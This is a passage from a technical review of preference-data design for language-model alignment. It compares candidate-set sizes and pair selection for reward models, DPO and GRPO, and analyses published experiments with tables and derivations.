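| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
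| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Reddit replies) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beat both safety-related datasets despite having the smallest margins, a result that connectivity can explain but margins cannot. UltraFeedback did best, with larger margins than SHP but less connectivity. Four datasets are too few to establish much, particularly since one shares its source with the test. PKU-SafeRLHF also slightly beat HH-RLHF, even though it had about a quarter of the connectivity.

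### How many labels is a best-of-16 choice?

The advice to use large sets when labels are scarce depends on counting each choice of a best response as one label. A labeller produces one training pair whether there are two candidates or 16, but finding the best of 16 takes much more work. Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge the extra work but argue that it is modest, because a tournament can find the best of $N$ with at most $\lceil \log_2 N \rceil$ comparisons.

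That figure is the number of rounds in the tournament. A knockout among 16 has four rounds, with eight, four, two and one comparisons, which makes 15, or $N-1$. The two UltraFeedback datasets that gave equal accuracy then look like this:

| | 2,048 pairs, $N=16$ | 8,192 pairs, $N=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Generated responses | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Choices of a best response | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Comparisons, counting only rounds | 8,192 | 8,192 |
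| Comparisons needed to find the best | 30,720 | 8,192 |

At \$1 per human comparison, the $N=16$ dataset would cost \$30,720 to label and the $N=2$ dataset \$8,192. The $N=16$ dataset needs twice as many generated responses and 3.75 times as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy. Also finding the worst response for each prompt would raise its total to about 45,000 comparisons.

The developer would also discard most of the information from those comparisons. Each tournament produces 15 labelled pairs. At most one of them enters the training set, and none does if the best response was never compared with the random one. Training on all 15 would give 30,720 labelled pairs from the same 2,048 prompts.

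Large sets save labelling effort only if one choice among 16 responses takes less effort than four pairwise comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that this holds for images, where a person can see all the options at once, though they cite no measurements. For text, suppose that a labeller's time depends only on the amount of reading. A choice among 16 requires reading the prompt once and 16 responses, while four separate comparisons require reading four prompts and eight responses. The single choice is then faster when a response is shorter than three-eighths of the prompt. For 100-token summaries of a 1,000-token document, the single choice requires reading 2,600 tokens and the four comparisons require 4,800. For 500-token answers to a 50-token question, the totals are 8,050 and 4,200 respectively.

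This estimate favours large sets, because people have to reread long answers to compare 16 of them and may choose less reliably. Even with four responses, OpenAI's researchers agreed on the best one only about 60% of the time. The UltraFeedback experiment could not measure such errors, because the reward model that made the choices also defined the correct answers.

Choosing also takes little effort when a reward model can score each candidate separately. The $N=16$ dataset then needs 32,768 scores and the $N=2$ dataset 16,384. But labels are not scarce in that situation, and by the researchers' own rule $N=2$ is the better choice because it halves the number of responses to generate. The case for large candidate sets is therefore strongest when labels are scarce and the judge finds choosing among many responses almost as easy as choosing between two.

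### West-of-N: when a model does the choosing

In an earlier study, *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) found a large benefit from large response sets without extra human labels. They trained a preference model on half of a human-labelled dataset and used it to pick the best and worst of 64 responses to each remaining prompt. They then trained a new reward model on an equal mixture of human-labelled pairs and these artificial pairs.

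On summaries of Reddit posts, with an 11-billion-parameter model, they compared several ways of building the artificial pairs. The last column shows how often the best of 64 summaries, as picked by each reward model, beat a single summary from the fine-tuned model, according to a separate judge:

| Training data | Accuracy on human labels | Win rate of the selected summary |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human labels | 70.9% | 85.2% |
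| Plus two candidates, labelled by the model | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best-versus-random pairs | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best-versus-worst pairs | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Best-versus-worst pairs raised accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points in the tests, whereas doubling the number of human labels typically adds about one. Going from two candidates to 64 changed which of the preference model's predictions the new reward model learned from, without adding any information about human preferences. The preference model gets roughly three in ten ordinary pairs wrong, and training on such pairs passes on its mistakes. It is much more likely to be right about two responses at opposite ends of its ranking of a large set. GPT-4's judgements agreed with the artificial labels more often as $N$ grew.

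Best-versus-random pairs lowered accuracy in this experiment but worked well on UltraFeedback. Label errors can explain the difference. Pace and colleagues' model often mislabelled close pairs, whereas Skywork's scores on UltraFeedback were correct by definition, so close pairs did no harm. Large sets can therefore both widen the learned margins and make an imperfect judge's labels more accurate. The analysis by Pukdee and colleagues covers only the wider margins.

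Pace and colleagues show that if the preference model's predicted probability is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, the chance that the best-versus-worst label is correct approaches at least $1-2\varepsilon$ as $N$ grows, or 80% at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The condition has to hold for every possible pair, so it rules out the rare, large scoring errors that selecting among many candidates tends to turn up. The researchers looked for such errors and saw no decline up to $N=64$.

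Some of the improvement may come from the type of labelling model used. It compared two responses side by side, which tends to be more accurate than scoring each separately, and its accuracy on human labels was 72.5%. The new reward model scored responses separately and reached the same accuracy, so the gain may mainly be from matching the labelling model. Unlike the human-labelled pairs, the artificial pairs also came from the model whose outputs the reward model would later judge.

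West-of-N avoids the connectivity problem because half of its training pairs are ordinary human ones. An equal mixture has at least half the connectivity of the human pairs alone, however narrow the artificial pairs are. In the five-response example, best-versus-worst pairs at $N=16$ have a connectivity of 0.001, but mixing them equally with ordinary pairs raises it to at least 0.5. A developer who wants to keep comparisons between mediocre responses can therefore add some ordinary pairs instead of reducing $N$.

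This method requires extra computation but no human comparisons. The preference model needs 94 comparisons to find the best and worst of 64 candidates, so producing 1,000 pairs from 1,000 prompts takes 64,000 responses and 94,000 comparisons.

### Changing which responses the model generates

Developers can also change the base distribution, for example by sampling from a different model or filtering candidates before selection. For a comparison between responses $a$ and $b$, Pukdee and colleagues define the between mass as $F(a)-F(b)$, the base probability of responses that rank between the two. They recommend increasing it for the comparisons that matter. They argue that this means generating many mediocre responses that rank between harmful and acceptable ones for safety, many plausible but wrong solutions for reasoning, and an even spread of middling and good answers for general use.

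They tested this on three datasets, using 512 best-versus-random pairs at $N=4$ for each. In each test they ranked the responses to a prompt by reward, picked a band covering 30% of them, and made responses in that band either more or less common. The filter raises the band's share from 30% to 68% or lowers it to 8%.

- On PKU-SafeRLHF, accuracy rose most clearly when low-scoring responses became more common. It fell substantially when high-scoring responses did.
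- On GSM8K, accuracy rose when middle-scoring responses became rarer and fell when high-scoring ones became more common. The test pairs contrasted a correct solution with the highest-scoring wrong one, and the unfiltered model already produced mostly high-scoring solutions.
- On UltraFeedback, accuracy fell when the model concentrated on parts of the middle-to-high range and rose when those parts became rarer.

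The results show that the mix of candidates affects what a reward model learns, but wider margins do not explain the safety result. The margin depends on the ratio of $F(a)$ to $F(b)$, not on their difference. If an acceptable response is at the 50th percentile and a harmful one is at the 5th, making the bottom 30% more common raises the share of responses between them from 45% to 66%, but it also moves the harmful response up to the 11th percentile. The ratio falls from 10 to 6.8, and the target margin at $N=4$ falls from 6.9 to 5.8. When individual responses are rare, this change cannot widen the target margin of any best-versus-random pair. With best-versus-worst pairs, it would widen the margin in this example from 8.8 to 9.8, but the experiment did not use them. Better coverage is a likelier explanation, since more low-scoring candidates give the reward model more training examples of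 the kind of response it must reject in the safety test.

The filter is also hard to copy because it needs the true score of every response, which is what the reward model is supposed to learn. A developer would have to use a rough substitute, such as an older reward model. Making one band more common this way also means generating about nine responses for every four kept.

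## Experiments on the number of candidates in DPO training

A pair that is useful for training a reward model is not always useful for DPO. In the West-of-N experiments, reward models improved when they learned from the best and worst of 64 candidates. DPO directly changes the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, so its results depend on what kind of responses they are as well as which one is better.

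Developers who build DPO pairs this way often generate only four or five candidates per prompt. The SimPO paper from 2024 sampled five, scored them with a reward model and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, and later studies adopted the same number. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses per prompt, having a judge model score most of them from 1 to 10, pairing the highest with the lowest, and dropping pairs in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) also uses four candidates and keeps a pair only if its two composite scores differ by at least 1.0. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the 300-billion-parameter model Ling, describes pairing the best and worst of $N$ responses on tasks with definite answers.

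### From two candidates to 400

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested whether generating more candidate answers per prompt would give better policies. They started from four models: Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B after supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, and Meta's and Mistral's own Instruct versions. Each model generated $N$ answers to each prompt from UltraFeedback, and the reward model ArmoRM scored them. The researchers then trained the model with DPO, in a single pass, on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. A larger $N$ therefore changed which two answers formed the pair, but not the number of prompts, pairs or updates.

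Going from two candidates to five improved all four models. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Starting model | Before DPO | 2 candidates | 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 7.5% | 10.7% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 6.9% | 15.1% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 31.9% | 45.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 22.0% | 31.0% |

Increasing the number of candidates beyond five brought little further improvement. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 13 percentage points between $N=2$ and $N=5$, but less than two between $N=5$ and $N=20$, where it reached 46.9%. It then dropped to 43.0% with 60 candidates, 43.1% with 200 and 42.0% with 400. The fine-tuned Llama model fluctuated without improving, the fine-tuned Mistral model declined, and Mistral-7B-Instruct improved slightly before declining.

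The decline is small enough that chance may explain part of it. The difference between 45.2% and 46.9% means little on a benchmark of AlpacaEval's size, and Xiao and colleagues report only one score per setting. Three low scores in a row, at 60, 200 and 400 candidates, are harder to attribute to chance. The raw win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct also fell, from 47.9% with five candidates to 42.0% with 400.

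SimPO may have the same problem. With 400 candidates it reached 44.6% in Xiao and colleagues' implementation, while the SimPO paper reported 53.7% with five. Some of this gap comes from differences in implementation, since the SimPO paper also reported a higher result for DPO with five candidates, 48.2% against Xiao and colleagues' 45.2%.

### Choosing a pair by its position in the score distribution

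To find out which responses caused the decline, Xiao and colleagues generated 200 responses to each prompt and selected seven by score: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven responses form 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets for each of the four models and trained 84 policies.

In most cases, the best pair was an answer scoring two standard deviations above the mean and one scoring two standard deviations below it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.2% with this pairing, compared with 43.1% with the best and worst of the same 200 answers. If scores are normally distributed, about five of the 200 answers fall more than two standard deviations below the mean, so the better rejected response was roughly the fifth-worst rather than the worst.

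Training on pairs of similar responses worked poorly. When the chosen response was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected response was one standard deviation above it, the same model reached only 34.6%. No pairing made a model worse than it was before DPO.

Xiao and colleagues repeated 11 of the pairings with 400 answers per prompt. The table below sorts their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by the margin each pairing would have if scores were normal, in which case the best and worst of 400 would lie about 3.0 standard deviations from the mean:

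| Chosen response | Rejected response | Margin, in standard deviations | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2 above the mean | 1.0 | 28.4% |
| 2 above the mean | 1 above the mean | 1.0 | 35.2% |
| Best | 1 above the mean | 2.0 | 42.3% |
| 2 above the mean | Mean | 2.0 | 46.8% |
| Best | Mean | 3.0 | 48.2% |
| 2 above the mean | 1 below the mean | 3.0 | 48.4% |
| Best | 1 below the mean | 4.0 | 48.3% |
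| 2 above the mean | 2 below the mean | 4.0 | 50.7% |
| Best | 2 below the mean | 5.0 | 49.1% |
| 2 above the mean | Worst | 5.0 | 39.4% |
| Best | Worst | 5.9 | 42.0% |

Widening the margin between the chosen and rejected responses raises the win rate a great deal up to about three standard deviations. Beyond that it makes little difference, unless the rejected response is the worst of the set, in which case the win rate falls sharply. Wider margins also explain the early gains from extra candidates. The best and worst of two are 1.1 standard deviations apart on average, and the best and worst of five are 2.3 apart. Training on these pairs gives win rates of 31.9% and 45.2%, close to those of other pairings with similar margins.

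In the table, when the chosen response was the best of 400, using an average response as the rejected one did almost as well as using one two standard deviations below the mean (48.2% against 49.1%). Xiao and colleagues describe the lower position as crucial, but it seems to be enough to avoid using the very worst response as the rejected one.

The researchers also tried rejected responses three and four standard deviations below the mean, which gave 44.1% and 43.6%, about the same as using the worst of 200. These two results add little information, because 200 normally distributed scores include a score more than three standard deviations below the mean only about a quarter of the time, so the response closest to either position is usually the worst of the 200.

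Their practical remedy is to use the worst of five random candidates as the rejected response and the best of all $N$ as the chosen one. The worst of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, however large $N$ is, so it stays within the range that worked well. With this rule, the win rates of all four models rose as $N$ increased from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. With Skywork, a different reward model, the win rates rose and then levelled off. Scores on four academic benchmarks, including GSM8K, stayed roughly the same as $N$ increased.

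The gain is small given that using 400 candidates instead of five requires generating 80 times as many responses. Pairing the best of 400 with a response two standard deviations below the mean gave 49.1%, about four points more than Xiao and colleagues got with five candidates and less than one point more than the SimPO paper reported for DPO with five.

### Tests with other models and other pairs

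Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, argue that a pair should differ a lot in quality and little in anything else. Their distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) measures this as

$$\mathrm{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)-0.5}{e+p+1},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $e$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and $p$ is the absolute difference between their log probabilities under the reference model. If two pairs have the same difference in reward but one needs 200 edits and the other 400, with $p$ at 50 and 100, the first has about twice the DCRM. For each prompt, the method computes this value for every possible pair and trains on the highest.

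On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which had a length-controlled win rate of 12.57% before training, the method reached 22.41% with five candidates and 23.35% with eight. Training on ordinary pairs of the best and worst of five candidates gave 22.36%. Going from five candidates to eight increased the number of possible pairs from 10 to 28 but raised the win rate by less than one point, which could be due to chance.

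With five candidates, the method gave a larger gain on another model, LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, raising its win rate from 22.8% to 24.8%. The selected pairs had a reward margin about 15% smaller than that of the best-and-worst pairs, but their difference in log probability was only about half as large. Similarity alone is not enough, since LLaMA-2-7B-Chat reached a win rate of only 14.8% when Huang and Goyal ignored the reward and chose the two most similar responses.

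*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) found no effect of $N$ within a narrow range, using a somewhat newer model. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in three rounds. In each round, the current model sampled $N$ responses to each prompt, GPT-4o added one of its own, and GPT-4o scored them all from 0 to 6. Every response that scored at least 5 became a chosen response, and in most cases the researchers paired it with every response that scored at least two points lower. The length-controlled win rates with one, three, five and seven samples were between 43.9% and 46.0%, with no trend.

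GPT-4o's response probably explains much of this result, because it provides a strong chosen response even when the model samples only once. Removing GPT-4o's responses, or changing either of two other parts of the procedure, lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points. Switching between two learning rates also changed results against an older opponent by 5 to 10 points. In 2024, Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and the number of training pairs changed with $N$. They also used GPT-4o as both opponent and judge, so their win rates are not comparable with those of Xiao and colleagues.

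*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) compares pairs drawn from sets of eight and 64 responses in dialogue, using seven losses. Only a quarter of the pairs from the smaller sets had a reward gap as wide as the narrowest gap from the larger sets. DPO's results barely changed, and only IPO and a hinge loss, which is zero once a pair reaches a fixed margin, gained noticeably. The results were measured by reward, but reading the dialogues showed that two high-scoring policies had degenerated. In the one trained with IPO on sets of eight, "later" made up 69.9% of the output.

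Wang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Preference Data Synthesis for Proactive Prediction of the Next User Utterance*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict what a user will type next. They tested two, four, six and eight predictions per example. Scores from an AI judge rose from two predictions to four, then stayed flat or fell slightly. Each score was the highest among the generated predictions, so a larger set should have raised it even if training had no effect. The lack of improvement beyond four suggests that the extra predictions were either near-copies of the others or worse than them. This is a weak test of candidate selection, because Wang and colleagues made the preferred and rejected examples by revising or corrupting the model's reasoning instead of picking the best and worst of a set.

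| Test | Candidates per prompt | What stayed fixed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, best and worst | 2, 5, 20, 60, 200, 400 | Prompts, pairs and updates | 31.9%, 45.2%, 46.9%, 43.0%, 43.1%, 42.0% |
| Xiao and colleagues, four models, best of $N$ and worst of five | 5 to 200 | Prompts, pairs and updates | Rises, with one slight drop |
| Huang and Goyal, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, highest DCRM | 5, 8 | Prompts and pairs | 22.41%, 23.35% |
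| Tsai and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, all pairs with a clear gap | 1, 3, 5, 7, plus one from GPT-4o | Prompts and rounds, but not pairs | 43.9% to 46.0%, no trend |
| *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, DPO | 8, 64 | Training settings | Almost no change in reward |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, revised and corrupted reasoning | 2, 4, 6, 8 | The rest of the method | Better up to 4, then flat or slightly worse |

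Adding candidates clearly lowered performance only when Xiao and colleagues paired the best response with the worst. None of the other researchers measured win rates with more than eight candidates per prompt, and they mostly found that extra candidates soon stop helping.

### Are the rejected responses too easy?

Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting on extreme responses. They note that the expected reward gap between the best and worst of $N$ responses grows roughly as $2\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations. They put this gap into the DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(\cdot)$, which flattens as its argument grows, and conclude that the pairs provide less to learn from as $N$ increases. Their training curves seem consistent with this explanation, since best-and-worst pairs reached the lowest training loss of the six pairings they plotted but did not produce the best policy.

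The argument uses the reward model's scores where DPO's loss uses the policy's log ratios. Because the loss doesn't contain the reward model's scores, every pair starts training with the same weight, however far apart its rewards are. Xiao and colleagues trained three of their models with $\beta=0.01$, at which the weight falls slowly and is still 0.27 at a log-ratio difference of 100. For Mistral-7B-Instruct they used $\beta=0.1$, at which the weight falls after a much smaller change, yet that model declined less clearly than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

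The size of the margin also does not easily explain the results with 400 answers. Pairing the best answer with an answer two standard deviations below the mean gave a win rate of 49.1%, while pairing an answer two standard deviations above the mean with the worst answer gave 39.4%. The margin was about 5.0 standard deviations in both cases. If wide margins were themselves the problem, the two pairings should have done about equally well.

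This comparison assumes that scores are spread evenly around the mean. A few extremely low scores would put the worst response further below the mean than the normal model predicts. The sudden drop between 20 and 60 candidates may be a sign of such outliers, because under the normal model the worst response would move only from 1.9 to 2.3 standard deviations below the mean.

Other studies do not support a general rule against easy pairs. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), training on the pairs with the widest margins gave an average score of 61.0 on image tasks, compared with 60.8 for pairs with random margins. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that raising the quality of the chosen response improved every benchmark, but that varying the quality of the rejected response had no consistent effect when the chosen response was the best available. That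 study used public datasets with only a handful of responses per prompt, so its worst responses were ordinary poor ones rather than the rare failures that turn up about once in 400 samples.

A narrower version of the explanation fits better. The worst of several hundred answers may have an unusual fault, such as stopping in the middle or repeating a phrase. The policy can then lower its loss by avoiding a fault it almost never produces, while learning little about the weaknesses of its normal answers. That would explain both the low training loss and the poor win rate. Huang and Goyal's results are consistent with this. Across their training sets, the gain in win rate correlated at −0.55 with the difference in log probability between the two responses and at 0.43 with the reward margin. However, much of that variation came from mixing responses from different models rather than from changing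 $N$.

### Scorer errors and limited diversity

Selecting from a large set also favours responses that the reward model misjudges, as in the over-optimisation experiments, so some chosen responses would be overrated. These errors do not seem to cause the decline. When the rejected response was two standard deviations below the mean, choosing the best of 200 responses gave 48.1%, and choosing one two standard deviations above the mean gave 48.2%. Reward model errors may still explain why the highest-scoring response was no better to train on than one that several others outscored.

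Scoring errors among the lowest-scored answers are harder to rule out. If the reward model gives a good answer a very low score, DPO lowers the probability of good text. Pace and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with best-versus-worst labels more often as the number of candidates grew to 64, which counts against this explanation, but they used a different scorer and tested it on summaries. Xiao and colleagues' results with the Skywork reward model don't resolve the question, because they used it with their remedy, which avoids the extreme low scores. A direct test would have a second judge compare the lowest-scored answer with the fifth-lowest. If the judge usually prefers the lowest-scored answer, the reward model is ranking these answers incorrectly. If the judge finds it clearly worse, the problem is that the policy learns little from rejecting it.

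Huang and Goyal suspect, but did not test, that their gain from eight candidates was small because all the candidates came from one model and so resembled each other. Wang and colleagues also found little new meaning in the extra predictions when they read them. Limited diversity can explain a plateau, since another near-copy adds nothing to a set, but it cannot explain the fall in Xiao and colleagues' results. There, the same 400 answers gave 42.0% or 49.1% depending on which one was used as the rejected response.

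The evidence therefore suggests that the lowest-scoring response is the main cause of the decline, but it does not show whether that response is unusually bad or was scored incorrectly. Taking the worst of five responses avoids both problems.

### More candidates also meant more generation

In all these comparisons, the total number of generated responses grows with $N$. UltraFeedback has roughly 60,000 prompts, so generating five candidates per prompt requires 300,000 responses, 20 requires 1.2 million and 400 requires 24 million. A developer limited to 300,000 responses could generate 200 candidates per prompt for only 1,500 prompts.

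Comparing set sizes at an equal total number of generated responses would probably make very large sets look worse. Best-and-worst pairs from 200 candidates did no better than pairs from five when both used the full set of prompts, so they are unlikely to do better with one-fortieth as many prompts. The remedy would probably look worse too, because its gain of a few points would have to make up for the loss of nearly all the prompts.

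In the little evidence available, extra pairs from the same prompts are a poor substitute for new prompts. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that 325 pairs from 65 sonnet prompts gave no improvement over supervised fine-tuning, while 65 pairs from 65 prompts gave a very small one. These differences are too small to be strong evidence. Ling's developers also found that adding data by repeating prompts did not necessarily improve DPO.

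It is less clear whether two or five candidates per prompt work better. With 120,000 responses, a developer could generate two candidates for each of 60,000 prompts or five for each of 24,000. Xiao and colleagues ran the first design, with a result of 31.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but not the second. Tsai and colleagues' results suggest that five candidates can work well with fewer prompts. Their first training round used about 21,000 prompts and raised the win rate from 31.7% to 39.0%, more than half of the total gain after three rounds. GPT-4o's responses contributed to that gain, so a fair test would train the same model on both designs without responses from a stronger model.

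## Responses per prompt in online reinforcement learning

Most of the DPO experiments fixed their training pairs before training. Online reinforcement learning instead generates new responses from the current policy before each update, scores them and trains on all of them. A larger $N$ therefore requires more generation throughout training and also changes each update.

### Comparing each response with the rest of its group

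Let $R_i$ be the reward of response $y_i$, and let $s_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ be the direction in parameter space that makes that response more likely. Moving the parameters along $R_i s_i$ raises the expected reward on average, but single steps are very noisy. If two responses have rewards of 10 and 11, this rule makes both more likely, and the slightly larger step for the better one only matters after many samples.

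Subtracting a baseline from every reward reduces the noise. Probabilities sum to one, so $s_i$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses, and a fixed baseline leaves the average update unchanged. With a baseline of 10.5, the better response goes up and the worse one goes down. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict a suitable baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) needs no such network, because it uses the average reward of the other $N-1$ responses to the same prompt:

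$$A_i^{\mathrm{RLOO}}=R_i-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j.$$

The result, called the advantage, takes the place of the reward in the update. The sum leaves out $R_i$ because a baseline that depends on the response itself can bias the update. GRPO subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the whole group, including $R_i$, and then divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i^{\mathrm{GRPO}}=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

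Including $R_i$ in the mean turns out to be harmless. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that $R_i-\mu$ is exactly $(N-1)/N$ times the RLOO advantage, and a developer can absorb that constant into the learning rate. The division by $\sigma$ is the only real difference. For the four answers about the sky, the advantages are:

| | A | D | B | C |
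|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| RLOO advantage | 1.50 | 0.83 | 0.17 | −2.50 |
| GRPO advantage | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.11 | −1.65 |

GRPO also keeps PPO's limit on how far one update can move the policy, and developers often add a KL penalty. The derivations below omit both.

### The update for right-or-wrong rewards

Suppose a program gives each correct response a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, and $k$ of the $N$ responses are correct. The mean is then $k/N$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(N-k)}/N$. Substituting these into the GRPO formula gives two possible advantages:

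$$A_+=\sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k}},\qquad A_-=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{N-k}}.$$

Let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be the averages of $s_i$ over the correct and the incorrect responses. The update for the prompt is the average of $A_i s_i$ over the group:

$$\frac{k}{N}A_+\bar s_+ +\frac{N-k}{N}A_-\bar s_-=\frac{\sqrt{k(N-k)}}{N}\,\big(\bar s_+-\bar s_-\big).$$

The contrast in brackets sets the direction, and the factor in front, which equals $\sigma$, sets the strength. With eight responses, the factor is 0.50 if four are correct, 0.43 if two are and 0.33 if one is. It is zero if all eight are correct or all are wrong.

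RLOO multiplies the same contrast by $k(N-k)/\big(N(N-1)\big)$. A group of eight with one correct response has 44% of the weight of an evenly split group under RLOO, compared with 66% under GRPO. Dividing by $\sigma$, as GRPO does, therefore shifts training towards prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

For a prompt that the policy solves with probability $p$, RLOO's factor averages $p(1-p)$ at every group size, so adding responses makes the update less noisy without changing its average. GRPO's factor also averages $p(1-p)$ at $N=2$, but it approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in large groups, so increasing $N$ also gives hard problems more weight relative to those of medium difficulty. At $N=2$, a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time gets 19% as much weight as one that it solves half the time. This rises to 25% at $N=8$ and 44% in the limit.

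### How far GRPO resembles DPO

With two responses, one of them correct, the GRPO update is $\tfrac12(s_+-s_-)$, which points in the same direction as DPO's gradient step on the same pair. In a larger group of $N$ responses with $k$ correct, $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ equals the average of $s_i-s_j$ over all $k(N-k)$ pairs of a correct and an incorrect response. Two correct responses among eight, for example, give 12 such pairs. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, derive this form and conclude that GRPO is "secretly" DPO. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) independently derives the same contrast. GRPO can also match MPO, a loss over a whole set of responses. With two correct responses out of four, GRPO gives each response exactly the same weight as MPO does at the start of training.

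GRPO and DPO both raise the probability of good responses and lower that of bad ones, but they optimise different objectives. Wu and colleagues define a contrastive loss broadly enough to cover almost any method that does this, whatever weights it uses. DPO gives a pair less weight as the policy moves away from the reference on that pair. GRPO at $N=2$ gives the same weight to every mixed pair, meaning one correct and one incorrect response, and its training signal weakens only because mixed pairs become rarer as the policy improves. At a success rate of 95%, fewer than one pair in ten is mixed. DPO can also learn from a preference between two correct answers, which a correctness check would score the same.

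### Silent groups

A group whose responses all get the same reward has no contrast and is silent. For independent responses with success probability $p$, this happens with probability

$$p^N+(1-p)^N.$$

Larger groups are silent less often, but they also use more responses. The last two columns of the table divide the share of informative groups by the number of responses in each:

| Responses per prompt | Silent at $p=0.5$ | Silent at $p=0.05$ | Informative groups per 1,000 responses, $p=0.5$ | Informative groups per 1,000 responses, $p=0.05$ |
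|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 90.5% | 250 | 48 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 81% | 219 | 46 |
| 8 | 0.8% | 66% | 124 | 42 |
| 16 | 0.003% | 44% | 62 | 35 |
| 32 | almost never | 19% | 31 | 25 |

The number of informative groups per response never rises above its value at $N=2$. Adding a response to a group of $N$ turns a silent group into an informative one only if the first $N$ agree and the new one differs, which has probability

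$$p(1-p)\big[p^{N-1}+(1-p)^{N-1}\big].$$

For $N\geq 2$ the bracket is at most 1, so each response after the second adds at most $p(1-p)$. A group of two is informative with probability $2p(1-p)$, an average of $p(1-p)$ per response. The average is the same for a group of three and lower for larger groups. The loss is small on hard problems. At $p=0.01$, increasing the group size from two to 32 reduces the number of informative groups per response by only about 13%, because nearly every response is wrong at either size.

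Silent groups are common. Bay and Yearick used published success rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset to calculate that 44% of groups would be silent at $N=8$. Drawing groups directly from the recorded responses gave a rate within two percentage points of that figure. Some training recipes, such as DAPO, discard silent groups and sample replacements. This fills each update with informative groups but doesn't save the compute used to generate the silent ones.

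### What a larger group improves

If large groups do not yield more informative prompts for the same generation, any advantage has to come from better updates. A rough calculation for RLOO shows how large that advantage could be. Assume that the $s_i$ of a response is mostly noise unrelated to whether the response is correct, and that each update uses $B$ responses in total. The variance of the update is then

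$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\frac{N}{N-1}\,a+N\,w\right),$$

where $a$ is the noise from responses to one prompt, and $w$ measures how much the ideal updates for different prompts differ from one another. Raising $N$ makes the baseline more accurate, which reduces the first term. It also leaves fewer prompts in each update, which increases the second.

Moderate group sizes give nearly all the benefit of a better baseline. The factor $N/(N-1)$ is 2 at $N=2$, 1.14 at $N=8$, 1.07 at $N=16$ and 1.03 at $N=32$. If $a$ is 49 times $w$, the variance is lowest at $N=8$, about 7% higher at $N=16$ and 56% higher at $N=2$. If prompts differ more, the best group size is smaller. The formula cannot be used to choose $N$ in advance, because the ratio of $a$ to $w$ depends on the model and the prompts and changes during training. It does suggest that $N=8$ and $N=16$ should perform similarly when the total number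 of responses is equal.

Wu and colleagues attribute GRPO's low noise to the contrast between correct and incorrect responses. If the $s_i$ of correct and incorrect responses to the same prompt are correlated, subtracting one from the other cancels shared noise. But when the two have the same variance, a plain difference is less noisy than the correct response's term alone only if the correlation exceeds 0.5. Wu and colleagues argue that responses from one model to the same prompt are correlated, but they don't measure how strongly.

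### Two responses against sixteen

Wu and colleagues tested $N=2$ against $N=16$ by training three models on 7,500 maths problems, either from the MATH dataset or sampled from a set called DAPO-Math. The table gives accuracy averaged over five maths tests, with 32 responses sampled per test problem:

| Model and training problems | Before training | $N=2$ | $N=16$ | Training hours, $N=2$ and $N=16$ |
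|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 2.1 and 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 2.4 and 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 7.1 and 38.4 |
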